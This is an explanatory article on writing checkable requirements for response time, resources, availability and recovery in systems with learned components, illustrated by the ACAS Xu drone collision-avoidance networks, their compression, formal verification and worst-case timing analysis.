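# Specifying response time, resource use, availability and recovery for AI-enabled systems

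## What these requirements say, and what changes when a component is learned

A behavioural requirement is a checkable statement of how quickly a system must deliver its function, what resources it may use, how much of the time it must be available, and which failures it must recover from. A payment service, an aircraft's collision-avoidance computer or a chatbot might, for example, have to respond within half a second, run on a computer with two gigabytes of memory, and be available for all but a few hours of the year. Software engineers have written such requirements for decades. Many systems now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from written rules, and some of the older ways of writing and checking requirements work poorly for it.

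### From a wish to a requirement

Suppose a company wants an assistant that answers customers' questions from its product manuals, and the first draft of the specification reads: "The assistant must be fast and reliable." No test can settle whether a finished system meets that sentence, because two people with different ideas of "fast" can both be right. An engineer who wants a checkable version has to fill in six parts. For the word "fast" alone, the result might look like this:

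| Part | Content for the help assistant |
|---|---|
| Triggering event | A signed-in customer submits a question of up to 200 words |
| Operating conditions | Up to 300 questions a minute, all servers running |
| Response | The customer's screen shows the complete answer |
| Measure | Time from submission to the last word on the screen |
| Threshold | At most 4 seconds for 99% of questions in each calendar month |
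| Method of checking | Timestamps from customers' browsers; a load test at 300 questions a minute before each release |

The scheme resembles an older one, the "quality attribute scenario". According to arc42's *specify quality requirements*, a guide for software architects, Len Bass and his colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute coined that term for a template that also has six elements: the source of an event, the event, the affected part of the system, the environment, the response and a metric. The guide adds that the full template can be impractical and that a short requirement can often omit the source.

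The method of checking is harder to leave out. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large online services, recommends specifying how engineers measure each target and under what conditions it holds. Where they measure can be enough to change whether the system meets its target. For example, a server may reply on time while a slow script on the web page keeps the customer waiting, and only measurement in the browser will record that delay.

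### Time and resources

Latency is the time from a request or a sensor reading to the response. It varies from one request to the next, so a requirement has to specify a statistic of the distribution, and the average is a poor choice. Google describes a service whose typical request takes about 50 milliseconds while 5% of requests take twenty times as long. If those slow requests take one second each and the rest take 50 milliseconds, the average is 97.5 milliseconds. The service would meet a limit of "100 milliseconds on average" even though one request in twenty takes a second.

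Engineers therefore use percentiles. The 99th percentile is the latency that 99% of requests do not exceed, and "tail latency" is the latency of the slowest few. A specification can set limits at several percentiles to control the distribution of latencies. One of Google's examples allows 1 millisecond for 90% of calls, 10 milliseconds for 99% and 100 milliseconds for 99.9%. The tail matters more when one task needs many calls. If a task makes 20 independent calls, each with a 1% chance of being slow, the chance that at least one is slow is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

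Percentiles suit services that people can wait for. A flight-control program that runs 50 times a second and meets its deadline at the 99th percentile is late once every two seconds on average. For such programs, engineers require a worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long the program can take on given hardware for any permitted input. Testing alone seldom establishes this bound, because the longest time measured is shorter than the true worst case unless the tests included the slowest input with the hardware in its slowest state. Engineers therefore also have to analyze the program and the processor.

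A compute budget limits the memory, processing, energy, tokens or money that a component may use for a task. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models read and write.) The budget needs to state the amount of work it covers. For example, "at most 450 joules" allows 0.9 joules per image if the task is to process 500 images, but 2.5 joules per image if there are only 180.

### Availability and recovery

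The second half of the wish, "reliable", concerns failures. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out the standard vocabulary. A fault, such as a broken part or a design mistake, causes an error, which is an incorrect value or configuration inside the system. If nothing catches the error, the system departs from its specified or expected behaviour, which is a failure. Fault tolerance means detecting and correcting the error before it causes a failure, and resilience means recovering or adapting afterwards. The paper also separates safe failures, such as a faulty train coming to a halt, from unsafe ones.

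Availability is the share of time, or of requests, for which a service works as specified. Over time, it follows from two averages:

availability = mean time between failures / (mean time between failures + mean time to repair)

Here the mean time between failures counts only running time, from the end of one repair to the next breakdown. A service that runs for 999 hours on average and then needs one hour of repair has an availability of 999/1000, or 99.9%. Murphy, Beyer and colleagues (2016), in *Site Reliability Engineering*, the handbook that contains Google's chapter, tabulate the downtime that each level permits:

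| Availability | Per year | Per month | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.65 days | 7.2 hours | 14.4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 8.76 hours | 43.2 minutes | 1.44 minutes |
| 99.99% | 52.6 minutes | 4.32 minutes | 8.64 seconds |

Four minutes a month leaves an engineer little time to wake up, log in and find the fault, so a service at the 99.99% level needs mostly automated repairs. For services that fail partially, or whose load varies over the day, Murphy and colleagues prefer to measure the share of operations that fail. Under the time-based formula, an hour's outage reduces measured availability by the same amount at noon as at four in the morning, but under the request-based one the amounts are very different.

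Such a target is called a service level objective. It sets a numerical value for a measured property of a service over a stated period. For the help assistant, it might be "99.9% of valid questions receive an answer in each calendar month". Google distinguishes the objective from the indicator, which is the measured property, and from the service level agreement, which is the contract that sets consequences, such as a rebate, for missing the objective. Its engineers advise against a target of 100%. With a 99.9% target, they treat the permitted 0.1% of failures as an "error budget" and use the amount remaining to help decide when to release new software.

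An availability figure doesn't specify how long a single outage can last. A service is 99.9% available if it stops once a year for 8.76 hours, or if it stops for 3.6 seconds every hour. A company that could tolerate the short stops but not the long one also needs a recovery time objective, which is the longest time allowed between a failure and the return of the service. Many specifications add graceful degradation, a planned move to reduced but acceptable service when something fails. For example, the help assistant might show a plain keyword search of the manuals. The search would be a fallback, which is a simpler system, another supplier or a person that takes over when the main component fails.

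A fallback raises availability only to the extent that its failures are independent of the main system's. If two suppliers are each available 99% of the time, with instant switching between them and unrelated outages, both are down for 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, and the pair reaches 99.99%. If a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as a data centre that both rent, the pair reaches only about 99.9%. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several components meant to back each other up.

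### "Non-functional" requirements that describe behaviour

Textbooks and companies usually call all of the above "non-functional requirements", on the theory that functional requirements describe what a system does and non-functional ones describe how it does it. The label affects how companies treat these requirements. Earlier interview studies found that companies document them vaguely, often without numbers, and test them less thoroughly than functional ones.

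Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016), in *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, checked the theory against real documents. They collected 346 requirements that five companies had labelled as non-functional or as quality requirements in 11 specifications, for railway, finance, automotive, travel, traffic and building-management systems. They dropped 56 that were out of scope or unintelligible and split compound ones into single statements, which gave them 530. Of these, 74.7% described behaviour. The other 25.3% described how engineers should build or represent the system, for example that it must run on the operating system OS/2. Of all 530, 51.5% described behaviour visible from outside, so a tester could in principle write a system test for each.

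Of the 530 requirements in the sample, 37 (7.0%) concerned timing, 21 (4.0%) resource use and 11 (2.1%) recovery. Only 72 of the 396 behavioural requirements included time or probability. Some of the examples describe behaviour but still cannot be checked. One traffic-management specification required that "critical software components shall be restarted upon failure when feasible". This gives an event and a response but no time limit, and the exception "when feasible" could excuse any outcome.

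The percentages depend partly on the classifiers' judgement. In a pilot round, independent raters agreed so little that Eckhardt and colleagues rebuilt the scheme, and two of them then classified every item together. The category also depended on wording, so "shall authenticate the user" counted as external behaviour while "shall contain an authentication component" counted as internal structure. Eleven specifications are too few to give a rate for the industry. The main result holds by a wide margin, though, and supports the working rule that a limit on time, resources or recovery should be tested, just as a function should.

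Eckhardt and colleagues took their categories from ISO/IEC 9126, an international standard that lists the qualities of software. ISO/IEC 25010 has since replaced it, and ISO/IEC 25059 adapts the list to AI systems. Habibullah (2025) counts eight top-level qualities in the adapted list in *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Gothenburg. A team can use these quality models as checklists, for example to notice that it forgot recovery, but it has to set the thresholds itself.

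### What a learned component changes

A learned component is right some percentage of the time, whereas a conventional sorting routine always returns the list in order unless it has a bug. Developers can usually trade some of a learned component's accuracy for speed or lower memory use by choosing a smaller network or storing its numbers less precisely. The four-second limit for the help assistant is easy to meet with a model that answers badly. Any limit on time or resources therefore needs an accompanying minimum quality requirement, such as "at least 90% correct on a fixed set of 1,000 graded questions".

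*PLAIground* (Gravara, Marcelino and colleagues, 2026) offers a current written form for this pair. It describes a software framework for workflows that combine several models. For each step, the developer writes a "task contract" with two parts. The functional part specifies the task, such as object detection with the classes "fire" and "smoke". The other part sets objectives for minimum quality, such as accuracy or recall (the share of real fires that the model finds), and for maximum latency, cost or energy. The contract does not specify a model. The framework keeps a list of candidate models with measured profiles and may swap one for another while the workflow runs.

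Their wildfire experiment illustrates why both kinds of objective are needed. Three versions of an image detector ranged from 88.6% to 92.8% in accuracy and from 485 to 2,492 millijoules per image in energy, so gaining about four percentage points took five times the energy. The task was to process 500 images on 450 joules, using a small computer that stood in for hardware on a satellite. The most accurate detector got 93.9% of its images right but ran out of energy after 180, so it got only 33.8% of the full 500 right. The detector that used the least energy finished on 242 joules with 88.4% correct. The framework's selection program, Pixie, switched between two detectors and finished on 438 joules with 91.3% correct. If the contract had required correct results on 90% of all 500 images, only the switching strategy would have met both limits, but the lowest-energy detector would have satisfied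 a contract with the energy limit alone.

Pixie keeps a moving average for each limited resource and computes its headroom as (limit − average) / limit. If the smallest headroom falls below a lower threshold, Pixie switches to a model that uses fewer resources; if it rises above an upper threshold, Pixie switches to a more accurate one. After each switch it waits for a set number of observations, so that noise does not make it switch back and forth.

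Two features of the rule limit what the contract can guarantee. First, an average can stay within its limit while the tail exceeds it. Second, Pixie monitors latency, cost and energy during operation but takes accuracy from profiles measured beforehand, so if smoke looks different this season, accuracy can fall below the quality floor without Pixie detecting it. There is also a gap in how requirements for a whole workflow are divided among its steps. PLAIground divides a total budget for time or money in proportion to what each step's candidate models use on average, but Gravara and colleagues have no such rule for accuracy and call its division an open problem. Dividing accuracy is difficult because the total depends on how errors in different steps interact. Three steps that are each right 95% of the time give a correct final result about 86% of the time if errors are independent and any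 error is fatal, but that figure changes if a later step repairs or ignores earlier mistakes.

Running time also changes when a component is learned, and how it changes depends on the kind of model. A fixed image network performs nearly the same number of multiplications for an image of empty sky as for one of a burning forest, so its timing is steadier than that of much conventional code. A text generator computes its answer one token at a time, so a latency limit means little without a specified output length.

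Learned components can also fail without stopping. After a faulty update, the help assistant might give fluent but wrong answers in two seconds each. Its latency would be excellent, and its availability would be 100% if measured as the share of requests answered. Google's chapter lists correctness among the things every system should track, but adds that reliability engineers are usually not responsible for it, since it often depends more on the data than on the infrastructure. That division of labour is reasonable for a search index, but with a learned component it can mean that no alarm detects the most likely kind of failure, unless "works as specified" in the definition of availability includes the quality floor and somebody samples the answers.

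Evidence about a learned component also goes out of date sooner. When a programmer changes a conventional function, colleagues can read the change, trace what depends on it and repeat the relevant tests. Retraining, however, may change every number in a network. If the network's structure and the hardware stay the same, old measurements of memory and speed mostly still apply, but old accuracy figures do not. If a supplier replaces the model behind an online service, both kinds of measurement may no longer apply. A requirement for a learned component should therefore name the version that the evidence covers and the tests to run after an update.

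Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that testing the learned component could ever be enough on its own where failures are dangerous. Critical systems may need a failure rate below one in a billion demands. To be 95% confident of a rate below 1/n from testing alone, an engineer needs about 3n trials without a failure, which here means three billion. Conventional engineering supplements testing with a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which they think a trained network does not allow. They would trust the network as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts, such as a separate runtime monitor that checks the network during operation and can trigger the fallback. The main difficulty, they concede, is that a monitor for a self-driving car has to know where the other vehicles are, which usually requires another learned component. Other researchers try to gain assurance from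 the network itself through careful training and examination, and Bloomfield and Rushby expect real systems to mix the two approaches.

### How practitioners define and measure them

*Classification and Challenges of Non-Functional Requirements in ML-Enabled Systems* (De Martino and Palomba, 2023) identifies 30 kinds of non-functional requirement in 69 papers. Evidence from practice looks more limited: *Non-functional requirements for machine learning* (Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff, 2023) draws on interviews with ten practitioners in the winter of 2020–21 and a later survey with 42 respondents, of whom up to 30 could be analysed, depending on the question.

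The two groups differed on what a requirement should apply to. Eight of the ten interviewees set requirements for the model, while 21 of the 29 survey respondents set them for the whole system, five for the model and three for the data. The choice matters because a four-second limit leaves the model far less time when it also has to cover the network, the document search and the screen.

These requirements were harder to measure than to define. Of 25 survey respondents, 19 agreed that measurement is hard because there are no baselines, or accepted reference values against which to judge a result. Nearly all (93%) agreed that measurements depend on context. Several interviewees struggled to explain how they record measurements; the answers included checklists, interviews, custom scripts and a tracing tool. One interviewee, a safety expert in the vehicle industry, knew of no way to measure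 the safety of a machine-learning system beyond testing it and judging the results. Another said that retraining has no counterpart in older software and raises the questions of when to do it, how, and with which data.

Opinions on recovery differed by workplace. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents from industry rated fault tolerance at 4.11 on average, academics at 3.67, and people who worked in both at 2.88. With around ten people in each group, the gap may be due to chance. The study is also limited because half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden, the researchers recruited through their own contacts and social media, and all the answers date from before language-model services became common. It is better evidence that these difficulties exist than of how widespread they are.

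Habibullah's thesis adds seven group interviews with 19 people from five automotive companies who build the software cars use to perceive their surroundings. The interviewees also found it hard to put numbers on quality requirements and to break a goal for the whole vehicle down into requirements for a model and its training data. Habibullah proposes a five-step framework. A team selects and ranks the qualities that matter, defines each one and the parts of the system it covers, settles trade-offs between qualities, decides how to measure each, and writes the requirements with a template. Five practitioners commented on the framework in four interviews. No team has yet used it in a case study, and the thesis leaves that for future work.

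One example requirement in the thesis is that the object-detection function must detect objects within 0.001 seconds inside the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and traffic the makers designed the vehicle for. It includes a response, a threshold and a reference to operating conditions, which is more than many of the industrial examples from 2016 had. But it doesn't specify when timing starts, which computer the function runs on, or whether one late frame in a hundred is acceptable. It also doesn't limit how many objects the function may miss, so a detector that overlooks half the pedestrians could meet it. A fuller version would start timing when a complete camera frame arrives, set 0.001 seconds as the worst case on the production computer, and require the function to find a stated share of the pedestrians in a named set of test recordings. It would also require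 both tests to be repeated after every retraining.

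## Fitting aircraft collision avoidance into a memory limit

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. It belongs to ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), the planned successor to the alerting system that large commercial aircraft must carry today. Once a second, ACAS Xu compares the drone's position and motion with those of a nearby aircraft, the "intruder", and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the drone's heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3 degrees per second.

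An early version of the collision avoidance system needed more memory than certified aircraft computers offer. In 2016 researchers solved the memory problem by replacing the system's data with a neural network a thousandth of the size. But the network was slower than the original version and sometimes issued different advisories, and much of the later research is about what can be proved about the network.

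### A table of 600 million scores

Seven values describe an encounter: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers divided each value into steps, which gave a grid of 120 million situations, or states. For every state, a table holds a score for each of the five advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the best score.

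The scores come from dynamic programming, which finds good decisions by working backwards from the end of an encounter. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, give the equation for a simplified system that uses climbs and descents:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the score of advisory a in state s, and r(s, a) is the immediate reward. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that state s′ comes next. The sum is over all possible next states, and the maximum is over the next advisory a′. A turn that does no harm now still scores badly if it often leads to states in which every advisory is poor.

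The raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers made it 180 times smaller by removing grid points in regions where the scores vary smoothly. That left 600 million scores, or 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that this was still too large for older aircraft computers. Modern hardware can hold such a table, but certifying a new aircraft computer is slow and expensive, so the software should run on the older ones. They have no formal size limit, but a version under 120 megabytes would fit.

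### Compressing the table into a network

*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) tests two ways of shrinking the table. The first, "origami compression", stores nearly identical or mirror-image parts of the table only once. The second trains a neural network to take the seven values as input and reproduce the five scores. The network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, total about 600,000 and occupy 2.4 megabytes.

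Training reduces a "loss", a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are. The usual loss for numerical outputs is the squared error, but it works badly here because the two best advisories often have nearly equal scores. Suppose the table gives weak left a score of 10.0 and clear of conflict 9.8. If the network outputs 9.85 and 9.95, each score is off by only 0.15, but the drone flies straight on instead of turning. Outputs of 10.15 and 9.65 would have the same squared error but leave the advisory unchanged.

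The researchers therefore used an asymmetric loss, which adds a penalty when the network underestimates the best advisory's score or overestimates any other advisory's score. The penalty factor for the best advisory is four times as large, because each state has one best advisory and four others. With this loss, the network kept 90–94% of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72–74% under plain squared error. ACAS Xu needs the scores as well as the best advisory, so the researchers did not use the simpler approach of training the network only to pick the best advisory. Because its sensors are imperfect, the system adds up the scores from several possible states, weighted by each state's probability.

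Even so, the best advisory differed from the table's in 2.07% of states, or about 2.5 million. To test whether this mattered, the researchers simulated more than 1.5 million encounters with sensor noise and counted near mid-air collisions, in which an intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

| Version | Memory | Probability of a near mid-air collision | Encounters with an alert | Run time (table lookup = 1) |
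|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | over 2 GB | 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ | 55.5% | 1 |
| Origami, least loss of detail | 812.6 MB | 1.545 × 10⁻⁴ | 55.5% | about 1.3 |
| Origami, greatest loss of detail | 172.7 MB | 1.554 × 10⁻⁴ | 62.6% | about 1.3 |
| Neural network | 2.4 MB | 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ | 53.1% | about 100 |

Only the network used less than 120 megabytes, and it also had fewer near collisions than the table it imitates. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network's smoothness. The table uses the nearest grid point, so its advisories change in jumps, while the network's scores vary continuously, which led to an earlier turn in some encounters. However, the improvement depends on few events. If all encounters had counted equally, the probabilities would correspond to about 232 near collisions for the table and 191 for the network. The encounters were also mostly near misses, and the researchers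 warn that the reduction in alerts might not hold in a broader sample.

Saving memory made each evaluation slower. One evaluation took 0.32 milliseconds on a workstation with graphics processors, about 100 times as long as a table lookup, although an optimized mathematics library reduced this to 0.077 milliseconds. The system has one second to finish its evaluations, but the 2018 paper notes that it must handle up to 30 intruders, with several possible states for each, which means hundreds of evaluations per second on an old processor. At 0.6 milliseconds each, the paper's figure for a modern computer, 500 evaluations take 0.3 seconds. A processor four times slower would take 1.2 seconds and miss the deadline.

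Julian and colleagues first tried deleting connections from the network. Deleting 60% of them doubled the error and still gave too small a gain in speed. They then trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation and five previous advisories. Only one has to run for any given state, and the run time fell to 0.97 times that of the table. Together, the 45 networks take up about as much memory as the single network.

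The first set of 45 networks was less safe than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near collision was 1.846 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ for a revised version of the table. One problem was an abrupt penalty in the table, which a smooth function fits poorly, so the researchers removed it from the training data and applied it by formula afterwards. The other was that the asymmetric loss had widened the gap between the best and second-best scores, so the small adjustments that ACAS Xu makes to the scores in flight no longer changed the advisory as intended. After the researchers corrected both problems, the probability fell to 1.451 × 10⁻⁴. Turn reversals also fell, from 4.8% to 3.1%, still above the revised table's 2.7%. The networks now met the limits on memory and average time, but they still didn't match the table exactly.

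### What Reluplex proved about single outputs

A simulation covers only the encounters that somebody runs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that can prove a statement about every input in a given range, and reports applying it to the 45 small networks. Each network has 300 hidden units. A unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive ("on") and zero otherwise ("off").

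If an engineer knew which units were on, the network would reduce to linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, could determine whether any input in the range gives a forbidden output. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations. To avoid trying them all, Reluplex starts from a candidate solution that breaks the on-off rule at some units and repairs these one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only for units that it has repaired several times. After each step it narrows the range of values that the units can take. Reluplex often needed to split on only about 10% of the units.

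The program searches for an input that violates the property. If it finds one, the engineer can examine it, and if the search ends without finding one, the property holds for the whole range. Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Running times varied widely. Checking one property took under eight hours in total for 42 networks, while checking another took about 110 hours for 41 networks and timed out on four more.

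The researchers ran 171 checks of ten properties, testing some on a single network and others on nearly all of them. Reluplex proved the property in 130 checks, found a violation in 36 and timed out in five. Thirty-five of the violations were of the property that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so the mistake was in the requirement. The remaining violation was a real disagreement between a network and the table, which simulations had also revealed, and the researchers planned to retrain that network.

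The 130 proofs could be wrong because Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed. It monitors the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues say that this doesn't guarantee a correct result. *Reluplex* also covers only one kind of fully connected network. Later work has built on it, including *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

A larger limitation is that the properties describe which advisory a network gives, not whether the drone avoids the intruder, which depends on how both aircraft move and on every earlier advisory. One property covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and flying towards the drone, with both aircraft at 960 feet per second or more. Reluplex proved on all 42 networks tested that "clear of conflict" is never the best-scoring advisory in this situation, so the network will always advise a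 turn. But the aircraft are closing at over 1,900 feet per second, so if they are at the same altitude they will meet in less than a second, and no turn at 3 degrees per second will help.

To connect single outputs to safety, Julian and colleagues, in their 2019 paper on the simplified vertical system, call an advisory "safeable" if a strong follow-up advisory one second later could still prevent a collision. If a network issues a safeable advisory whenever one exists, an intruder that starts in a safeable position never gets too close. They divided the dangerous regions into 42,032 small pieces and ran Reluplex on each. It found counterexamples in 3,957, about 9%. Many lay on the border between "climb" and "descend", where the network would have had to switch advisories at one exact point. No approximation can be expected to do that, so the count overstates the danger, but the proof of safety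 still failed.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, included the aircraft's motion across the full range of speeds. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. These assumptions favour the system, so one that fails under them is very unlikely to be safe in real conditions.

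Searching forwards from every possible starting position would take too long, so they started from the collisions:

1. They changed the system so that it rounds the state to a grid before it runs a network. In the first attempt the steps were 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. Every state in a grid cell then gets the same advisory, and running the network once reveals which.
2. They divided all possible near collisions into 1,267,200 groups by position, speeds, heading, last advisory and whether the vertical separation was changing.
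3. For each group, they calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. This is possible because the last advisory fixes the turn rate.
4. They ran the networks on every grid cell in that earlier region and kept the cells in which the system would really have issued that advisory. The others cannot lead to this collision.
5. They repeated steps 3 and 4 from the remaining cells, one second further back each time. If no cells remained, the group was unreachable. If a cell lay more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, outside the system's operating range, they had a complete path from a normal start to a near collision.
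6. They replayed that path on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft missed each other, they halved the grid steps, one kind at a time, and searched again.

The search usually found a real near collision in less than a minute. In one, a drone flying at 140 feet per second began to turn as soon as a much faster intruder came into range, but still came within 309 feet of it. In a more worrying case, the drone had already cleared the path of an intruder approaching from behind, and the system turned it back into that path. Without the system, the aircraft would have missed each other. In a third case, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but far apart as inputs to a network.

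Bak and Tran got a proof for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes, involved 3.7 million cases, and covers only the version that rounds its inputs. They found that the original networks allowed a near collision at 964 feet per second.

They also tested how well random simulation would have found these failures. Under their own favourable assumptions, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number in the 2016 study. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near collisions on average. With changing vertical separation, the average was 0.07, so most batches would have found none. Of the 150 million same-altitude encounters, none with a drone faster than 452 feet per second ended in a near collision, whereas the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

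These results apply to early prototype networks. They also don't show that compression caused the failures, because Bak and Tran searched for failures only in the networks, not in the original table. The drone that turned too late might have done so with the table as well, since the problem was the range at which the system starts to act.

### Correcting known errors with a small table

If the network's only fault is that it departs from the table, its errors can be stored and corrected. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, run the trained network on every grid point and store each point where it is wrong, along with the correct advisory. In operation, the system checks this small correction table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The combination matches the original table at every grid point, however poor the network is,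 but a worse network needs a larger correction table.

The researchers, at the German Aerospace Center, released the first open-source implementation of the idea with their paper. They used two simplified public systems instead of ACAS X, one for turns and one for climbs and descents.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points at which the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
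| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A MiB, or mebibyte, is 1,048,576 bytes. Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4,096 MiB that a table for ACAS X would need and with the 512 megabytes in a current flight management computer. Both systems would fit in that computer, but the vertical one would exceed the 120 megabytes suggested for older hardware. The comparison with ACAS X is misleading because the simplified systems have far fewer states. For example, the horizontal one fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second. Storing the best advisory for every grid point in one byte would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the safety nets themselves.

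Much of the excess comes from a wasteful file format, which uses about 280 bytes per correction in the vertical system. The researchers estimate that a compact format would reduce that system's total to about 20 MiB. They also expect a safety net for the full ACAS Xu to be considerably larger than those in the experiment, because each part of its grid would have roughly 1.2 billion states instead of 53,792. The experiment shows that the method can guarantee agreement, but not how much memory it would save on the real system.

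The safety nets also lack the advisory scores that the 2016 network kept. Christensen and colleagues discarded the scores and trained their networks to pick the best advisory, which made them more accurate. Losing the scores changes nothing at a grid point, but ACAS Xu adds up scores over several possible states when its sensors are uncertain, and it can combine scores in a similar way when there are several intruders. A system that outputs only the best advisory can't do either in the same way. The response times, 20 to 57 microseconds on average, are far below the one-second cycle, but they come from a workstation and don't bound the worst case on an aircraft computer.

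Real aircraft are almost never exactly on a grid point, so the safety net rounds each measurement to the nearest one. The guarantee covers only the advisory for the rounded state, and the method does not show that this advisory is also right for the real state. In the horizontal system, the grid has distances of 40,000, 48,000 and 56,000 feet, and its angles are 9 degrees apart. An intruder at 43,000 feet is treated as being at 40,000 feet, and its direction can be off by up to 4.5 degrees, which at that distance is more than 3,000 feet to one side. At distances under 100 feet, the grid has steps of only 25 feet, but the angles are still 9 degrees apart.

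A 2021 version of the safety net covered the space between points. According to Christensen and colleagues, its developers divided the input space into boxes and used verification tools, including Reluplex, to try to prove that the network agreed with the table throughout each box. Boxes without a proof went into the correction table. That version covered only aircraft at the same altitude and one pair of speeds, and the new version has yet to be extended to continuous ranges.

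A safety net that agrees exactly with the original table also keeps any bad advisories in it, so it still needs a check that includes the aircraft's motion. Bak and Tran's method suits the safety net well because the net already rounds its inputs. A proof about the rounded system would apply to the system that flies, under the same assumptions about sensors and intruders. With speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second, close to those in the simplified horizontal system, Bak and Tran proved a rounded version of the ACAS Xu networks safe with a search that took about a minute.

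## Guaranteeing a neural network's response time on aircraft computers

The response times in the ACAS Xu studies are mostly workstation averages, but an aircraft computer has to deliver every advisory within its one-second cycle. ACETONE turns a trained neural network into C code whose running time engineers can bound in advance. The French aerospace research centre ONERA and partners in Toulouse developed the tool (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022), and a 2026 extension spreads the computation over several processor cores.

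### Why a percentile is too weak

A deadline is hard if a late answer counts as a failure. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) points out that being fast, which is what people often take "real-time" to mean, is not enough for safety-critical systems. A limit on the 99th percentile of response time permits one late run in a hundred but doesn't restrict how late those runs are or how many come in a row. At one advisory per second, 10,000 seconds of flight could include 100 late advisories. If they are scattered, they may do little harm, since a new one follows a second later. If all 100 fall in the same two minutes, the aircraft has no working protection for most of that time.

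Late runs often cluster because they share a cause. Thirty intruders require far more calculation than one, and a hot processor may lower its clock speed for minutes. A percentile measured over ordinary flights could therefore look excellent even if the system is late in the encounters it was built for.

### How engineers bound the running time

Worst-case execution time analysis bounds a program's running time without running it. ACETONE's developers use OTAWA, an open toolbox for this purpose. Such a tool reads the compiled machine code and divides it into blocks of instructions that always run from start to finish. It also records which blocks can follow which, giving every possible path through the program.

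The tool then calculates the most processor cycles that each block can take, using a model of the hardware. Memory is the difficult part. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small memory that answers in a few cycles, while the main memory may take dozens. The tool works out which data must be in the cache at each point, whatever path the program took to get there. Where it can't establish that the data is there, it has to allow for the slow access. Finally, it looks for the most expensive path:

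bound = max Σ c(b) × n(b)

Here c(b) is the most cycles that block b can take, and n(b) is how many times the program runs it. The maximum covers all combinations of counts that the program's branches and loop limits allow.

Suppose a network layer has 100 inputs and 50 outputs, so its innermost loop runs 5,000 times. If each pass takes at most 12 cycles with the data in the cache, the bound for the loop is 60,000 cycles. If the tool can't rule out an extra 30-cycle wait on every pass, the bound rises to 210,000, although the real program may never come close to that. An incorrect hardware model can make the bound too low, and a crude one can make it so high that no affordable computer could be shown to meet the deadline.

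A feed-forward network, in which data passes once from input to output, suits this analysis unusually well. The layer sizes fix the number of passes through every loop, whereas in ordinary software that number often depends on the data, and engineers have to find and justify an upper limit. The few branches that depend on data are short, such as a test of whether a number is positive, so nearly all paths take about the same time. ACETONE keeps these advantages by generating plain loops and giving every layer's output a fixed place in memory, so engineers also know the program's memory use before it runs.

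### Splitting a network across cores

A single core may be too slow for a larger network. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) note that the aviation industry is moving to multi-core processors but is not yet ready to use dedicated AI accelerators in flight. They therefore extended ACETONE to divide a network's layers among ordinary cores.

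A graph represents the network. Each layer is a node labelled with its worst-case time on one core, and each link is labelled with the time needed to copy the data to another core. Before ACETONE generates code, a scheduler assigns layers to cores and sets the order in which they run. A layer starts only when all its inputs are available, and then runs without interruption. The schedule may repeat a layer on several cores if recalculating its result is quicker than copying it.

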